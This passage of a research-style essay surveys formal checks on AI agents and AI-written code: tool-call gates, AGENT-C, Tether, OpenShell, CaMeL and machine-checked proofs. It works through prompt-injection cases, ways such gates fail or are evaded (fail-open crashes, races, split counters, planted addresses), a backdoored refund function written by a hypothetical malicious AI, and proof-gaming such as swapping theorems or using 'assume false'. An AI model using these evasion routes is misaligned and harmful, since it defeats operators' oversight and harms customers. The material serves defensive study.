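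A verifier with an SMT solver would accept the original version, since the solver would show that "the fee is 0 and the ticket is not refundable" is unsatisfiable. It would still reject other harmless programs, because a better checker makes such rejections rarer but does not eliminate them. For code this is often tolerable, because the author can usually rewrite the program in a form the checker accepts.

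A gate that judges one tool call at a time avoids Rice's theorem because it only evaluates a formula on known facts. It can still block calls it should allow if the formula is wrong. Reddy, Challaram and Basu measured this on the τ²-bench airline tasks in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026). Their cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, none of which appeared in the benchmark's correct solutions. Their gate for baggage changes blocked 42 calls, 40 of which appeared in those solutions.

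Despite the refusals, GPT-4o-mini completed more of its attempts with four gates, including both of these, than without them (42.0% versus 29.6%). Almost all of the gain came from the cancellation gate, because an improper cancellation also counts as a failed task. In one task, however, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five attempts. Reddy and colleagues also let a call through whenever a gate crashed, which avoids some wrongful refusals but makes the gates unsound.

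### Omissions and running totals

An agent can do harm by failing to act. If it never tells a passenger that the airline has cancelled her flight, there is no tool call for a gate to examine. *Event Systems and Access Control* treats obligations to act as liveness properties and notes that a deadline would be more natural in some applications.

An engineer can sometimes enforce a required step by making it a condition for a later one. For example, a gate can enforce the safety property "The agent may close a case only after it has notified the passenger." When Reddy and colleagues tried five gates on WorkBench, a benchmark of office tasks, only one ever fired, and it fired because the agent had left something out. This method works only if the agent attempts the later step. An agent that never closes the case can leave the passenger unnotified without breaking the rule.

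The alternative is a monitor that acts by itself. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), which concerns the European Union's data protection law, distinguishes between events that a monitor can observe, suppress and cause. A monitor can cause the erasure of someone's data if the company's software lets it. In *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (2025), Hublet and colleagues present EnfGuard, a tool that can cause such events at any time, so it can act before a deadline even if the system does nothing. This works well for erasing a record or sending a standard notice, but it helps much less if the missing action takes judgement, such as finding a stranded passenger a sensible alternative flight.

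Harm can also build up from steps that are each acceptable. Ray's example is an assistant that may transfer money, but not more than a cap c to any one recipient in a day. The checker keeps a separate total for each recipient and day, and allows a transfer of amount v only if

`spent(recipient, day) + v ≤ c`

Suppose the cap is $1,000 and the agent tries to send the same person $400, $400 and $300. The checker allows the first two transfers and refuses the third, which would bring the total to $1,100. A checker without memory would compare each transfer with the cap separately and allow all three. *Agenra* (2026), a policy language for agents, deducts an attempt from the quota even if its outcome is unknown. Otherwise an agent could repeat a transfer that had gone through just before the connection failed.

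Memory makes policies harder to analyse. An engineer may want to know whether a rule can ever block anything, since a rule that can't is probably a mistake. Ray shows that no program can always answer this if the policy language has two counters that can go up and down and rules can test whether they are zero. The question becomes decidable if counters only go up, rules compare them only with fixed limits, and each recipient's total is independent of the others. These restrictions still allow spending caps and the rule "send nothing after the user has revoked access".

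*Sapien* (2026) suggests how much richer rules help in practice. It uses AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent reads, and assumes that a hijacked agent will make any sequence of calls the policy permits. A plain list of the tools needed for each task blocked 82.7% to 86.8% of 949 attacks, depending on the model. Sapien's policies blocked 93.2% to 95.2%. These policies keep state, but they also restrict the arguments of calls, so keeping state may not account for the whole difference.

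A checker with memory can catch accumulated harm only if someone has specified what to add up and every contribution is counted toward the same total. The checker will keep two totals for a recipient with two bank accounts unless it has a reliable record of who owns them. Two copies of an agent with separate counters can together spend twice the cap. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that rules about the past also depend on who writes the record. If an agent may send e-mail only to addresses that have already come up in its work, an attacker can get an address allowed by putting it into a document that the agent will read.

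Keeping totals across conversations effectively joins many runs into one long run. A monitor could then track the average response time so far, even though Clarkson and Schneider's limit on the average over all runs is a hyperproperty. Keeping totals does not work for noninterference, which compares what the agent did with what it would have done if the secret had been different. It also doesn't help when what accumulates is not a number. For example, an agent could tell a competitor ten facts about the airline that are harmless individually but together reveal its plans for a new route. A checker can limit how many messages go to the competitor, but to stop this particular leak it would need a formula for what the ten facts reveal together.

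## How are checkers used on agents that act through tools?

Companies can now buy gates that check their agents' tool calls instead of building them. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an AWS service that applies automated reasoning to these calls and blocks those that violate a company's policies. A typical gate holds each call, looks up the facts it needs in records that the model cannot change, and uses a policy engine to decide whether to run the tool or refuse the call.

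A gate *fails closed* if it refuses a call whenever an error occurs, such as a malformed call, an unresponsive database or a solver timeout. The airline gates of Reddy and colleagues fail open instead, allowing the call when an error occurs. This does little harm in an experiment where nobody is trying to crash them. In a real booking system, a customer who discovered that a very long name crashes the cancellation gate could get any ticket refunded.

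The facts a gate relies on also have to stay true until the tool runs. Suppose a customer has $400 left of a refund allowance, and two copies of an agent each try to pay it out. If both gates look up the allowance before either payment goes through, both will release the $400. Engineers can prevent this with a database transaction, which makes the lookup and the payment a single step that no other program can interrupt.

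### What a simple gate adds

Reddy and colleagues measured how much such gates help. Their gates are short Python functions that read the proposed call and the database and return "allow" or "reject". The airline tasks of τ²-bench suit this test because the tools there do not enforce the policy themselves. In 78% of the failures of GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error.

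The researchers ran all 50 tasks five times with four gates and five times without. The agent's success rate was 12.4 percentage points higher with the gates, and 12.3 points higher when they repeated the experiment with 15 new runs per task. On the 26 tasks where a gate refused at least one call, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which may be chance. The agent also became more consistent, succeeding in all five attempts on 26% of the tasks with gates, compared with 8% without.

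In one task, the customer lies about a date to make a forbidden cancellation look permissible. Agents with gates handled this correctly in 16 of 16 runs, and agents without them in at most 1 of 16. Firmer instructions would probably not help, because the agent knows the rule but believes the false date. For the failures that involve no lie, Reddy and colleagues did not test whether repeating the rules in the prompt would have worked as well. Some of the gain may also come from the reason given with each refusal, which the agent can use to plan its next step.

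GPT-5.2, a stronger model, still attempted forbidden changes, and the gates refused calls in 43 of its 250 runs. Its success rate rose from 61.2% without the gates to 71.6% with them. This result is less certain, because the team did not repeat the experiment and the confidence interval for the gain goes as low as 0.4 percentage points. GPT-5.2 did worse with the gates on three tasks where they refused calls.

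A gate can make only correct refusals and still lower an agent's success rate. In a trial of five gates, removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate, but removing any of the other four raised it by 3 to 6 points. One of those four was a gate on passenger numbers, whose nine refusals were all correct. An airline may still want that gate because it blocks passenger changes that the policy forbids, but it should not expect the gate to increase the number of completed tasks.

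Gates also add little if the tools already enforce the policy. In τ²-bench's shop, the tools reject forbidden calls. On eight tasks there, the success rate was 62.5% without gates and 57.8% with them. The difference could be due to chance, and most of it came from a bug that made a gate block corrected calls. Reddy and colleagues recommend leaving out redundant gates or putting the policy into the tool.

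### Enforcing order while the model writes

The airline gates look at one call and the current database. Kamath and colleagues built AGENT-C for rules about the order of calls. It keeps a *trace*, a list of all tool calls so far with their inputs, their outputs and the relevant records. Developers write rules over the trace with words such as "before", "after", "for all" and "exists". Leaving out two conditions that deal with errors, the shop's rule for reading order o is:

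```
get_order_details(o) at step n  →
    for some earlier step m:
        the call at m was find_user_id_by_email
        and output(m) = owner(o)
```

AGENT-C translates the rule into a logical formula, adds the proposed call to the end of the trace, and uses an SMT solver to check whether the formula can still be true. When the agent tried to read Sofia Li's order straight away, the call broke the rule because there was no earlier step m. The same call would pass after an e-mail lookup that returned Li's identity. If another customer gave his own e-mail address and then asked for Li's order, the call would fail because output(m) would be his identity, not the order owner's.

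Most gates check a call only after it is finished, but AGENT-C can check it while the model is still writing it. If the solver finds that the text so far breaks a rule, AGENT-C can go back a few tokens, make the rejected choice less likely and let the model continue. It may keep the function name, for example, and replace only one argument. This requires access to the model's next-token probabilities, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not fully provide. With their models, AGENT-C checks each complete call and requests another if it fails. Both versions stop after a limited number of attempts, and neither runs a call that breaks a rule.

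Anyone who relies on AGENT-C has to trust the rules, their translation into logic, the solver, and the functions that look up records such as the owner of an order, but not the model. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to her PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send it there, despite instructions that forbade it. With AGENT-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a human.

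Kamath and colleagues tested two leading 2025 models on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench. "Conformance" means the agent followed the rules, and "utility" counts the tasks it completed without breaking any rules.

| Model | Conformance without AGENT-C | Conformance with it | Utility without AGENT-C | Utility with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
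| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

The 100% figure is unsurprising, since AGENT-C runs no call that violates its rules. The gain in utility is much smaller but more informative. If both measures count the same runs, AGENT-C made about 23% of Claude's runs comply with the rules, but the share of tasks completed rose by only 3.4 percentage points. In most of these runs, then, the agent followed the rules but still did not finish the task.

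AGENT-C raised utility more for weaker models. With the open model Qwen3-32B, utility on the shop tasks rose from 25.5% without any guard to 53.3% with AGENT-C. AgentSpec, which also checks calls against fixed rules, reached 37.4%. The learned monitor DynaGuard lowered utility to 9.6%.

### Following data through shell commands

A gate can read the names and arguments of a shop's tools, but programming agents also run shell commands, whose text may reveal little about their effects. A command that starts a Python script could delete a directory or send a file to a stranger. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for such agents, developed mainly at Google DeepMind, that runs each command before deciding whether to keep the results.

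Tether runs the command on top of a temporary layer of the file system, so that changes don't affect the real files. A proxy holds back outgoing network messages. Tether records the command's *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file or send data, and translates them into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as "read", "copy" and "upload". If the policy permits all the actions, Tether keeps the file changes and forwards the messages. If not, it discards both. An agent therefore gains nothing from a program that behaves well in a trial run and badly later, because Tether keeps the effects of the trial run itself.

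The policy can depend on labels that Tether attaches to files. In an example from the paper, a company's server inventory is labeled Sensitive and a status report is labeled Public. The agent may upload only Public files to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

| Command | Report's label before | Verdict | Report's label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | allow | Public |
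| Copy the inventory over the report | Public | allow | Sensitive |
| Upload the report | Sensitive | deny | Sensitive |

The first and third commands have identical text, and only the label distinguishes them. The label also persists through any number of intermediate copies, so the agent cannot remove it by first copying the inventory to a temporary file.

The agent might instead read the inventory and write what it remembers into the report. Tether therefore gives the agent itself a label T, which starts as Public. If "max" stands for the more sensitive of two labels, the rules for a file f are:

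```
agent reads f:    T := max(T, label(f))
agent writes f:   label(f) := max(label(f), T)
```

Once the agent has read the inventory, Tether marks everything the agent writes as Sensitive, whether or not the text contains anything from the inventory. This is nearly as strict as the automaton that guarded the airline's secret file. But a copy that never passes through the agent leaves T unchanged, so the agent can go on uploading other public files. Tether is similarly cautious about scripts. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data went from the first to the second.

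Policies of this kind can grow long, and their rules can interact in ways their author overlooks. Tether's policies are therefore written in Lean, where the same definition can be run as the monitor and used in proofs. Sistla and colleagues prove, for example, that rule order makes no difference and that a denied action leaves the labels unchanged. A policy author can also state an invariant, such as "no network access after reading a sensitive file", and prove that the policy guarantees it for every sequence of actions. Trying to prove this would expose an exception in one rule that undid another rule.

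These proofs are about abstract actions, so they protect the real files only if Tether translates system calls correctly. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation on many generated inputs but did not prove it correct. The trusted base also includes the operating system kernel, the tracing software, the temporary file layer, the proxy, and Lean with its compiler and runtime.

The evaluation of Tether used recorded runs of programming agents from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest (199 attacks and 218 harmless runs) and LinuxArena (145 attacks and 1,372 harmless runs). The policy was the same for every task, and only the files' initial labels changed. Among the runs that Tether can trace, it blocked every attack and wrongly blocked 2.3% of the harmless runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 5.0% on LinuxArena.

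The restriction to runs that Tether can trace excludes commands that pass data through a database or a background program. Tether can detect and block these commands, but legitimate work often needs a database. The restriction also excludes attacks that violate no rule about the flow of data. For example, an agent could plant a subtle bug in code it was asked to write without sending a sensitive file anywhere. Sistla and colleagues think no formal guard could stop such attacks without making the agent much less useful.

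### Checking a change of permissions

Many gates deny any request that no rule permits, so agents on long tasks repeatedly have legitimate requests refused. Somebody then has to widen the policy, and may widen it too far.

NVIDIA's *OpenShell* runs agents in sandboxes. A supervisor outside each sandbox checks the agent's network requests, and can let the agent read from a service while blocking it from making changes. The supervisor also keeps the real passwords and access keys, and adds them to a request only after it passes the checks. An agent that sent messages around the supervisor would still lack these passwords and keys.

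NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* explains how an agent can ask for more access. After a refusal, the agent receives a message with the host, the type of request and the missing rule. It then drafts a narrow rule, such as permission to change files in the documentation folder of one project. A developer approves or rejects the draft from outside the sandbox, and the agent can retry after approval. The agent may attach a justification, but the developer is supposed to judge the rule itself.

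People are not very good at this. Meijer warns that users who constantly have to approve an agent's actions start clicking "Allow" without reading. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, argues that manual review of permissions breaks down at the scale of agents, and builds on earlier work at AWS that proved facts about cloud permissions. If old(r) means that the current policy permits request r, and new(r) that the proposed policy permits it, the solver receives the formula

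`new(r) ∧ ¬old(r)`

and searches for a request that makes it true. Any such request is one that the change would newly allow. If none exists, the change adds no permissions at all.

Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) gives a small example from a similar tool for rules in the Common Expression Language. A rule allows network ports 80 and 443, but only on production computers. An agent tidies it up as follows:

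`is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443`

Because "and" (&&) binds more tightly than "or" (||), the new rule allows port 443 everywhere, even though it looks equivalent to the original. The verifier returns the case the agent got wrong, port 443 on a computer that isn't in production. Once the agent adds the missing brackets, the verifier confirms that the two rules are equivalent.

OpenShell's prover compares a proposed policy with a boundary that the operator has set. Suppose the boundary lets an agent read the list of known bugs in one project, and the agent proposes a rule for reading everything in the company's account. The solver finds a request that the proposal allows and the boundary does not, such as one for another project's source code. When the solver finds no such request, the proposal stays within the boundary for every request the prover's model covers. Either result is more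 reliable than the agent's explanation. The developer still has to trust that the prover's formulas match what the supervisor enforces, and that the operator set the right boundary.

An agent can stay within the boundary and still use a permission unsafely. For example, an agent with permission to edit a public documentation folder could write the server inventory into it. Sistla and colleagues criticise OpenShell for this reason: its lists of permitted requests cannot distinguish the two uploads in their example. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, reports that OpenShell is adopting Cedar, the language behind AWS's policy engine, partly because a program can always decide how two Cedar policies compare, and partly as a step towards rules about the order of actions. These aims are in tension because, as Ray showed for counters, some questions about policies become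 undecidable when the policy language has too much memory.

### Plans that an agent submits in advance

OpenShell and Tether limit the damage a deceived agent can do, while another approach makes some forms of deception ineffective. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in data the agent will read. In Meijer's example, Michelle asks an agent to summarise her e-mails, and one e-mail tells the agent to send the summary to an outside address and not to mention doing so. An agent that chooses its tool calls one at a time reads this e-mail before it chooses the next call, and may obey it.

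Meijer would have the agent write the whole program first: fetch the e-mails, summarise them, and show Michelle the summary. The steps are then fixed before the program fetches the malicious e-mail, so nothing in that e-mail can add another step. The e-mail may still distort the summary, because a language model has to read the e-mails to write it. Meijer suggests ordinary learned guards for the summarising step.

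The program could also be harmful from the start, for example if an attacker had hidden instructions in the description of a tool, so a verifier examines the program before any step runs. The policy for Michelle's company names the result of fetching e-mails as a source, and the text of any message to an address outside the company as a sink. The verifier uses static analysis, which examines a program without running it, to search for a path by which data could flow from the source to the sink. If it finds one, it rejects the program, and the agent never fetches the e-mails.

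Meijer has since described two ways of checking such plans. In *I've never seen anything scarier than an LLM with tool calls* (Meijer, 2026), the agent has to supply a machine-checkable proof along with its plan, much as Necula and Lee's users did with their packet filters. *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (AI Engineer, 2026), a write-up of the same talk, explains that types keep proposed actions separate from real effects, so a program can describe deleting a file without being able to delete it. In *Return of the Theorem* (Meijer, 2026), an SMT solver instead looks for a proof that the plan follows business rules written as Horn clauses, which are statements that if certain conditions hold, something follows. The agent has less to do, but a safe plan may fail the check because the solver cannot find the proof.

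Fixing the steps does not protect the values that pass through them. Suppose Michelle asks the agent to send a report to the address in Bob's latest note, and an attacker has changed the note. The program follows the correct steps but sends the report to the attacker. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) addresses this problem with CaMeL, a design that uses two language models. One sees only the user's request and writes the program. The other reads untrusted text and extracts values such as an address or a date, but cannot call any tools. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, it checks this record against a policy, which could forbid sending a confidential report to an address taken from an untrusted note.

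CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in place on AgentDojo, the benchmark of hidden instructions that Sapien also used. An agent without this defence completed 84%. Tether now uses labels for a similar purpose on files and shell commands, where there is no program written in advance to analyse.

Meijer acknowledges that nobody has formally measured how his design affects an agent's usefulness, though he expects that writing code helps a model to reason. The design is better suited to summarizing e-mails than to talking with an airline customer, who may mention halfway through that she wants to keep the return flight. The agent then has to write a new plan. If it has read untrusted text by then, that text can influence the new plan, and only the verifier would still protect Michelle.

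### What refusals cost

A gate that only looks up a few records adds little delay. Reddy and colleagues' gates make no calls to a language model. AGENT-C takes longer because it runs a solver and makes the model rewrite rejected calls. Tether has to trace every command, and its prototype evaluates policies inside Lean. Sistla and colleagues suggest writing a faster version in Rust for heavy use and testing it against the Lean definition. In OpenShell, an agent that needs a new permission waits for a developer to decide whether to grant it.

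Checkers can reduce the amount of work agents complete, which can be a bigger problem than delay. Dantas and colleagues use the term *verifier tax* for a result from one study on τ-bench. The gates in that study blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to do the tasks. At an airline, one such way would be to upgrade a ticket before cancelling it.

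This seems to contradict the experiments with AGENT-C and the airline gates, in which checks increased the number of tasks that agents completed within the rules. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. AGENT-C blocked every call that broke its rules, not 94% of them, which left fewer unsafe routes open. Also, if an agent completes few tasks safely and correctly, the gate is responsible only if the same agent would have done better without it. GPT-4o-mini completed fewer than a third of the airline tasks even before Reddy and colleagues added gates.

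The evidence for the tax is also limited. Dantas and colleagues note that it comes from a single study and needs replication, and they give seven of the nine main claims in their survey the lowest grade of certainty. The evidence against the tax isn't much broader, since it comes from the same family of benchmarks. Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates from the airline's policy and tested them on the same 50 tasks they used to select them, so the gates may do worse on new tasks.

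The benefit also depends heavily on how often an agent attempts something forbidden. On eight airline tasks chosen because they provoke violations, the gates of Reddy and colleagues raised success by 30 points, compared with 12.4 on the full set. On BFCL, a general benchmark of tool use, their gate blocked no calls in 200 tasks. To learn how much a gate would help or hurt, a company would have to run it on its own customers' requests and count both the calls it blocks and the tasks that end correctly and within the rules.

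## What does checking establish about code that an AI wrote?

A gate on tool calls constrains an agent only while the agent is working, but the software that many agents write keeps running after they finish. The gate can check where an agent saves a program, but that reveals little about what the program will do later. Someone has to check the program itself, and checks differ enormously in strength. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) complains that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things, and that verified systems can still have bugs.

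To compare the checks, suppose the airline asks an AI system for a function that calculates refunds. A customer who cancels should get back the price minus a fee, and never less than zero. The AI is malicious and delivers this:

```
refund(price, fee):
    if price == 313:
        return price
    if fee > price:
        return 0
    return price - fee
```

An accomplice who buys a ticket for exactly $313 can cancel it without paying the fee.

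### From compiling to proof

This function compiles. A compiler checks that the code is grammatical, that every name refers to something and, in many languages, that each value has the right type. All three branches return a number, so the backdoor passes these checks. Compiling untrusted code can also be dangerous in itself. Rust's standard build tool, for example, runs any build script that comes with a package, so malicious code can run before the compiler has finished checking the package. A gate that compiles untrusted code should do so inside a sandbox.

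Stricter types can exclude a whole class of errors. The type CancellableBooking did this for cancellations, and the same technique works for authorisation. Suppose the airline's software may show a passenger's record only after checking that the employee has permission to see it. In Rust, leaving out some definitions, the airline's engineers could write:

```
mod records {
    pub struct Permit { passenger: PassengerId }

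    pub fn authorise(user: &User, p: PassengerId) -> Option<Permit> {
        if may_read(user, p) { Some(Permit { passenger: p }) } else { None }
    }

    pub fn read(permit: &Permit) -> Record {
        fetch(permit.passenger)
    }
}
```

A Permit represents a successful check. Its field is private, so only code inside this module can create one, and `authorise` does so only if `may_read` returns "yes". Code elsewhere that skips the check has nothing to give to `read`, and the compiler rejects it:

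```
records::read(&p)
    error: expected `&Permit`, found `&PassengerId`

records::Permit { passenger: p }
    error: field `passenger` of struct `Permit` is private
```

The function `read` takes the passenger's identity from the permit, so the AI's code can't get a permit for one passenger and use it to read another's record. *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* (Fedorin, 2026) distinguishes intrinsic from extrinsic verification. The verification here is intrinsic because the rule is part of the program's own types. An extrinsic proof is a separate document about an ordinary program.

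An untrusted author can still get around the rule. It can call `authorise` with an administrator's account instead of the employee's, or keep a permit after the employee has lost access. It can also read a record with permission and then send it to a stranger. Rust has "unsafe" blocks, in which code can forge a Permit out of other data, so the gate must forbid them with a compiler setting that the AI cannot change. The types also don't catch the error in the refund function, because 313 is a valid number.

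Program verifiers such as Dafny can check conditions on the numbers themselves. The airline might require that whenever the price and fee are not negative,

`0 ≤ refund(price, fee) ≤ price`

An SMT solver then looks for a price and a fee that break the condition. If the AI's code did not handle fees larger than the price, the solver would find a case such as a $100 ticket with a $150 fee, where the refund is minus $50. But the backdoor passes again, because a full refund of $313 is within the limits. A function that always returned 0 would pass too. The AI can also change what is checked. Dafny has an `assume` statement that accepts a fact without proof, and after `assume false` every condition follows. The gate therefore has to reject such statements and keep its own copy of the conditions.

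The backdoor fails only when the specification fixes the function's full behaviour:

`for every price ≥ 0 and fee ≥ 0: refund(price, fee) = max(price − fee, 0)`

For a price of 313 and a fee of 50, the code returns 313 and the formula requires 263. The theorem is false, so no valid proof exists, and the AI has to remove the backdoor to get its code accepted. Random tests would probably have missed the backdoor, because only that one price triggers it.

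Even this theorem covers only the properties it states, and it does not rule out timing leaks, though a specification can cover those too. Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental cryptography library that language models wrote entirely in assembly language, for six kinds of processor. It has Lean proofs that each algorithm computes what its specification requires and that its running time does not depend on secret data. The developers let the models make the code as intricate as needed for speed, because its safety no longer depends on a person being able to follow it.

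### A proof of the wrong thing

An AI that writes both the code and the proof can replace the theorem with one that is easier to prove. For example, Lean's kernel would accept a proof that refund(price, fee) equals refund(price, fee), which is true of any function. Axiom, a company that uses AI agents to verify software, guards against this with a "comparator", a program that checks whether the agent has proved the theorem it was given. The comparator is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the test without doing the intended work. People at Axiom still review the specification and the *extraction*, the step that turns the program into a form that can be used in Lean proofs.

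The extraction needs this attention because a proof may be about a description of the code rather than the code itself. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an example from Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. He had Opus 5.5 formalise one of the company's software packages in Lean, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and race conditions (errors that depend on timing). Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but deny that such a run establishes that the code is correct. If the refund function's author also wrote its Lean description, they could leave out the line about $313.

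Specifications written in good faith also contain errors. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark in which AI systems write Lean programs and prove them correct. They found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of the benchmark's 161 entries.

### Fuzz tests as theorems

Most existing software has no formal specification at all. It often has *fuzz tests*, however, which run part of a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs them for open-source libraries. Each test has an entry point, a small function that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented a project with the company Theorem that turned such tests into theorems:

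`for every input x under 64 MB: entry_point(x) exits normally`

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that a normal exit means no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion. Some fuzz tests assert more than the absence of crashes, and the theorem covers those assertions too. For example, a test for a compression library might assert that decompressing a file restores the original.

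The theorem covers every input up to 64 million bytes, far more than testing could. A computer that tried a million inputs a second for ten years could get through every possible input of six bytes, but not every input of seven. Fuzzers find many bugs because they choose their inputs more cleverly than that, but they still try only a tiny fraction of the inputs the theorem covers.

Claude wrote proofs for 239 entry points in 123 libraries, and Rocq's kernel checked them. Anthropic says this took a few weeks. The proofs come to about 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that a program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, more than 30 per instruction. The proofs are too long for anyone to read, but if the kernel works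 correctly, people can rely on its check instead. The team derived the theorems automatically from existing tests, so Claude had little opportunity to choose easy ones.

No such proof exists for a program that can crash, so attempting the proofs also exposed bugs. OpenNET reports hundreds that fuzzing had missed, including logic errors and a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data, which attackers can often exploit. Claude also wrote fixes, which need separate scrutiny because a library that rejected every input would never crash either. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, the specifications that Claude could not prove, and the trusted components, and has invited others to verify the results.

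The theorems assume a single-threaded program with all its libraries built in and a fixed memory budget, running on a RISC-V processor under a mathematical model of Linux. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and load them separately from the main program. So the theorem about libexpat does not strictly apply to the copy on an ordinary laptop, though the bug fix helps there too. OpenNET adds that errors from multithreading and misbehaving hardware remain possible.

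When the code's author is untrusted, the larger limitation is that a proof covers only the property being checked. The airline's refund function never crashes, so the proof that it exits normally would still succeed with the backdoor in place. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules of how a program should work, and notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A saboteur would presumably prefer such a bug.

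Two smaller parts of the same project covered more than crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression method, conforms to the published standard, RFC 1950. The project also generated an interpreter, written in Rust, for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows the semantics of CPython, the usual Python interpreter. The proof compares the new interpreter with a formal description of CPython, which might be wrong, so a further test ran more than 1.7 million random Python programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 programs on which they differed were all known edge cases.

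### From twenty person-years to 102 days

Specialists used to write such proofs by hand, and the standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that its 8,700 lines of C do what their specification requires. The proof had about 200,000 lines and the project took about 20 person-years, an effort few other software projects could make. Early help from language models did not remove the need for experts. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert reports that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps but still needed a "project manager" to guide it.

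The closest modern comparison is *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, in which Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) of MIT verified xv6, a Unix-like teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. Claude Code wrote the proofs, but they designed the main abstractions themselves, and their prompts were about three times as long as their paper. The work took 102 days, including the time to develop their method. The proof is 1.6 million lines long, or 240 lines for each line of the kernel, compared with about 23 for seL4. The ratio is higher partly because they reasoned about individual machine instructions and about up to eight processor cores running at once, and probably also because no person had to write the proof or keep it short.

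One of Kaashoek and Zeldovich's theorems is that if a user types `echo hello world`, the computer can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages, even if the power fails and comes back in the meantime. This is a safety property, so a computer that printed nothing would satisfy it, and they suggest running the system to check that it produces output. They have not proved that every program keeps making progress, or that one program cannot learn another's secrets (a form of noninterference).

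Their most useful result for containing AI agents is a proof that no ordinary program running on xv6 can corrupt the kernel's memory, whatever instructions it contains, so the program itself doesn't need to be verified. Sandboxes for agents would benefit from a similar proof about Linux, as flaws such as Copy Fail show, but Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, thousands of times as many as xv6.

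The work on xv6 also uncovered 11 bugs in a kernel that students and teachers had been reading for years.

### Taking the compiler out of the trusted base

The 2009 proof of seL4 covered its C code, but a processor runs the machine instructions that a compiler produces from that code. If the compiler makes a mistake, the running program can do things that the theorem rules out. Someone could also tamper with the compiler. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a creator of Unix, described how a tampered compiler could insert a backdoor into a program whose source code looks clean. An AI system with access to a company's build tools could try the same thing.

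Engineers can deal with this by proving the compiler correct. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists CompCert, from 2005, as one of the first major successes of software verification, because it showed that a realistic C compiler could be proved correct. A researcher at zkSecurity avoids the compiler instead, by having AI agents write RISC-V assembly code directly and prove it correct in Lean, an approach that had seemed to require too much manual labour.

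The projects on OSS-Fuzz and xv6 instead prove facts about the compiler's output. Their theorems have roughly this form, where P is the property and the bytes are those of the compiled program:

`for every run of the machine model that starts with these bytes in memory: P(run)`

The source code does not appear in this statement. If the compiler mistranslates the code, the resulting bytes either still satisfy P or cannot be proved to satisfy it. The compiler can therefore be untrusted, like the AI or the users who submitted packet filters to Necula and Lee's kernel.

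Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives another reason to work with compiled programs: a model of the machine can be smaller than a complete model of a programming language, and it covers programs from many languages and compilers. The disadvantage is the amount of detail. Leip's team at the security company Zellic chose the x86 processors found in most PCs and servers, together with glibc, the C library that most Linux programs use. With glibc, even a trivial program runs a long start-up routine, which calls a function that compares two pieces of text. That function compiles to 14 RISC-V instructions in the simpler C library that Anthropic and Theorem used, but the version that glibc selects has 316 instructions, including 45 jumps.

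The project began in mid-September 2026, and by the end of October the team had a Lean proof about a complete x86 program, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. The team proved that every run that reaches the program's main function ends in a specified way. The theorem allows a crash during start-up but limits what the program may do before crashing. It also assumes the exact processor model of the team's test machine, a Linux kernel that never refuses a request for memory, and no interference from outside the program. These assumptions are narrow, but they are listed in the theorem's statement, whereas people who rely on a compiler usually have no list of the conditions under which it works.

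Proofs about compiled code still depend on the models of the processor and operating system (unless the proof covers the operating system too), the proof checker, the hardware and the wording of the theorem. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official RISC-V model they used and another in the tool that translates this model into Lean. Such a bug could let someone prove a theorem that is false of the real processor. The owner also has to make sure the computer runs exactly the file in the theorem. A new compiler version produces different bytes, which need a new proof.

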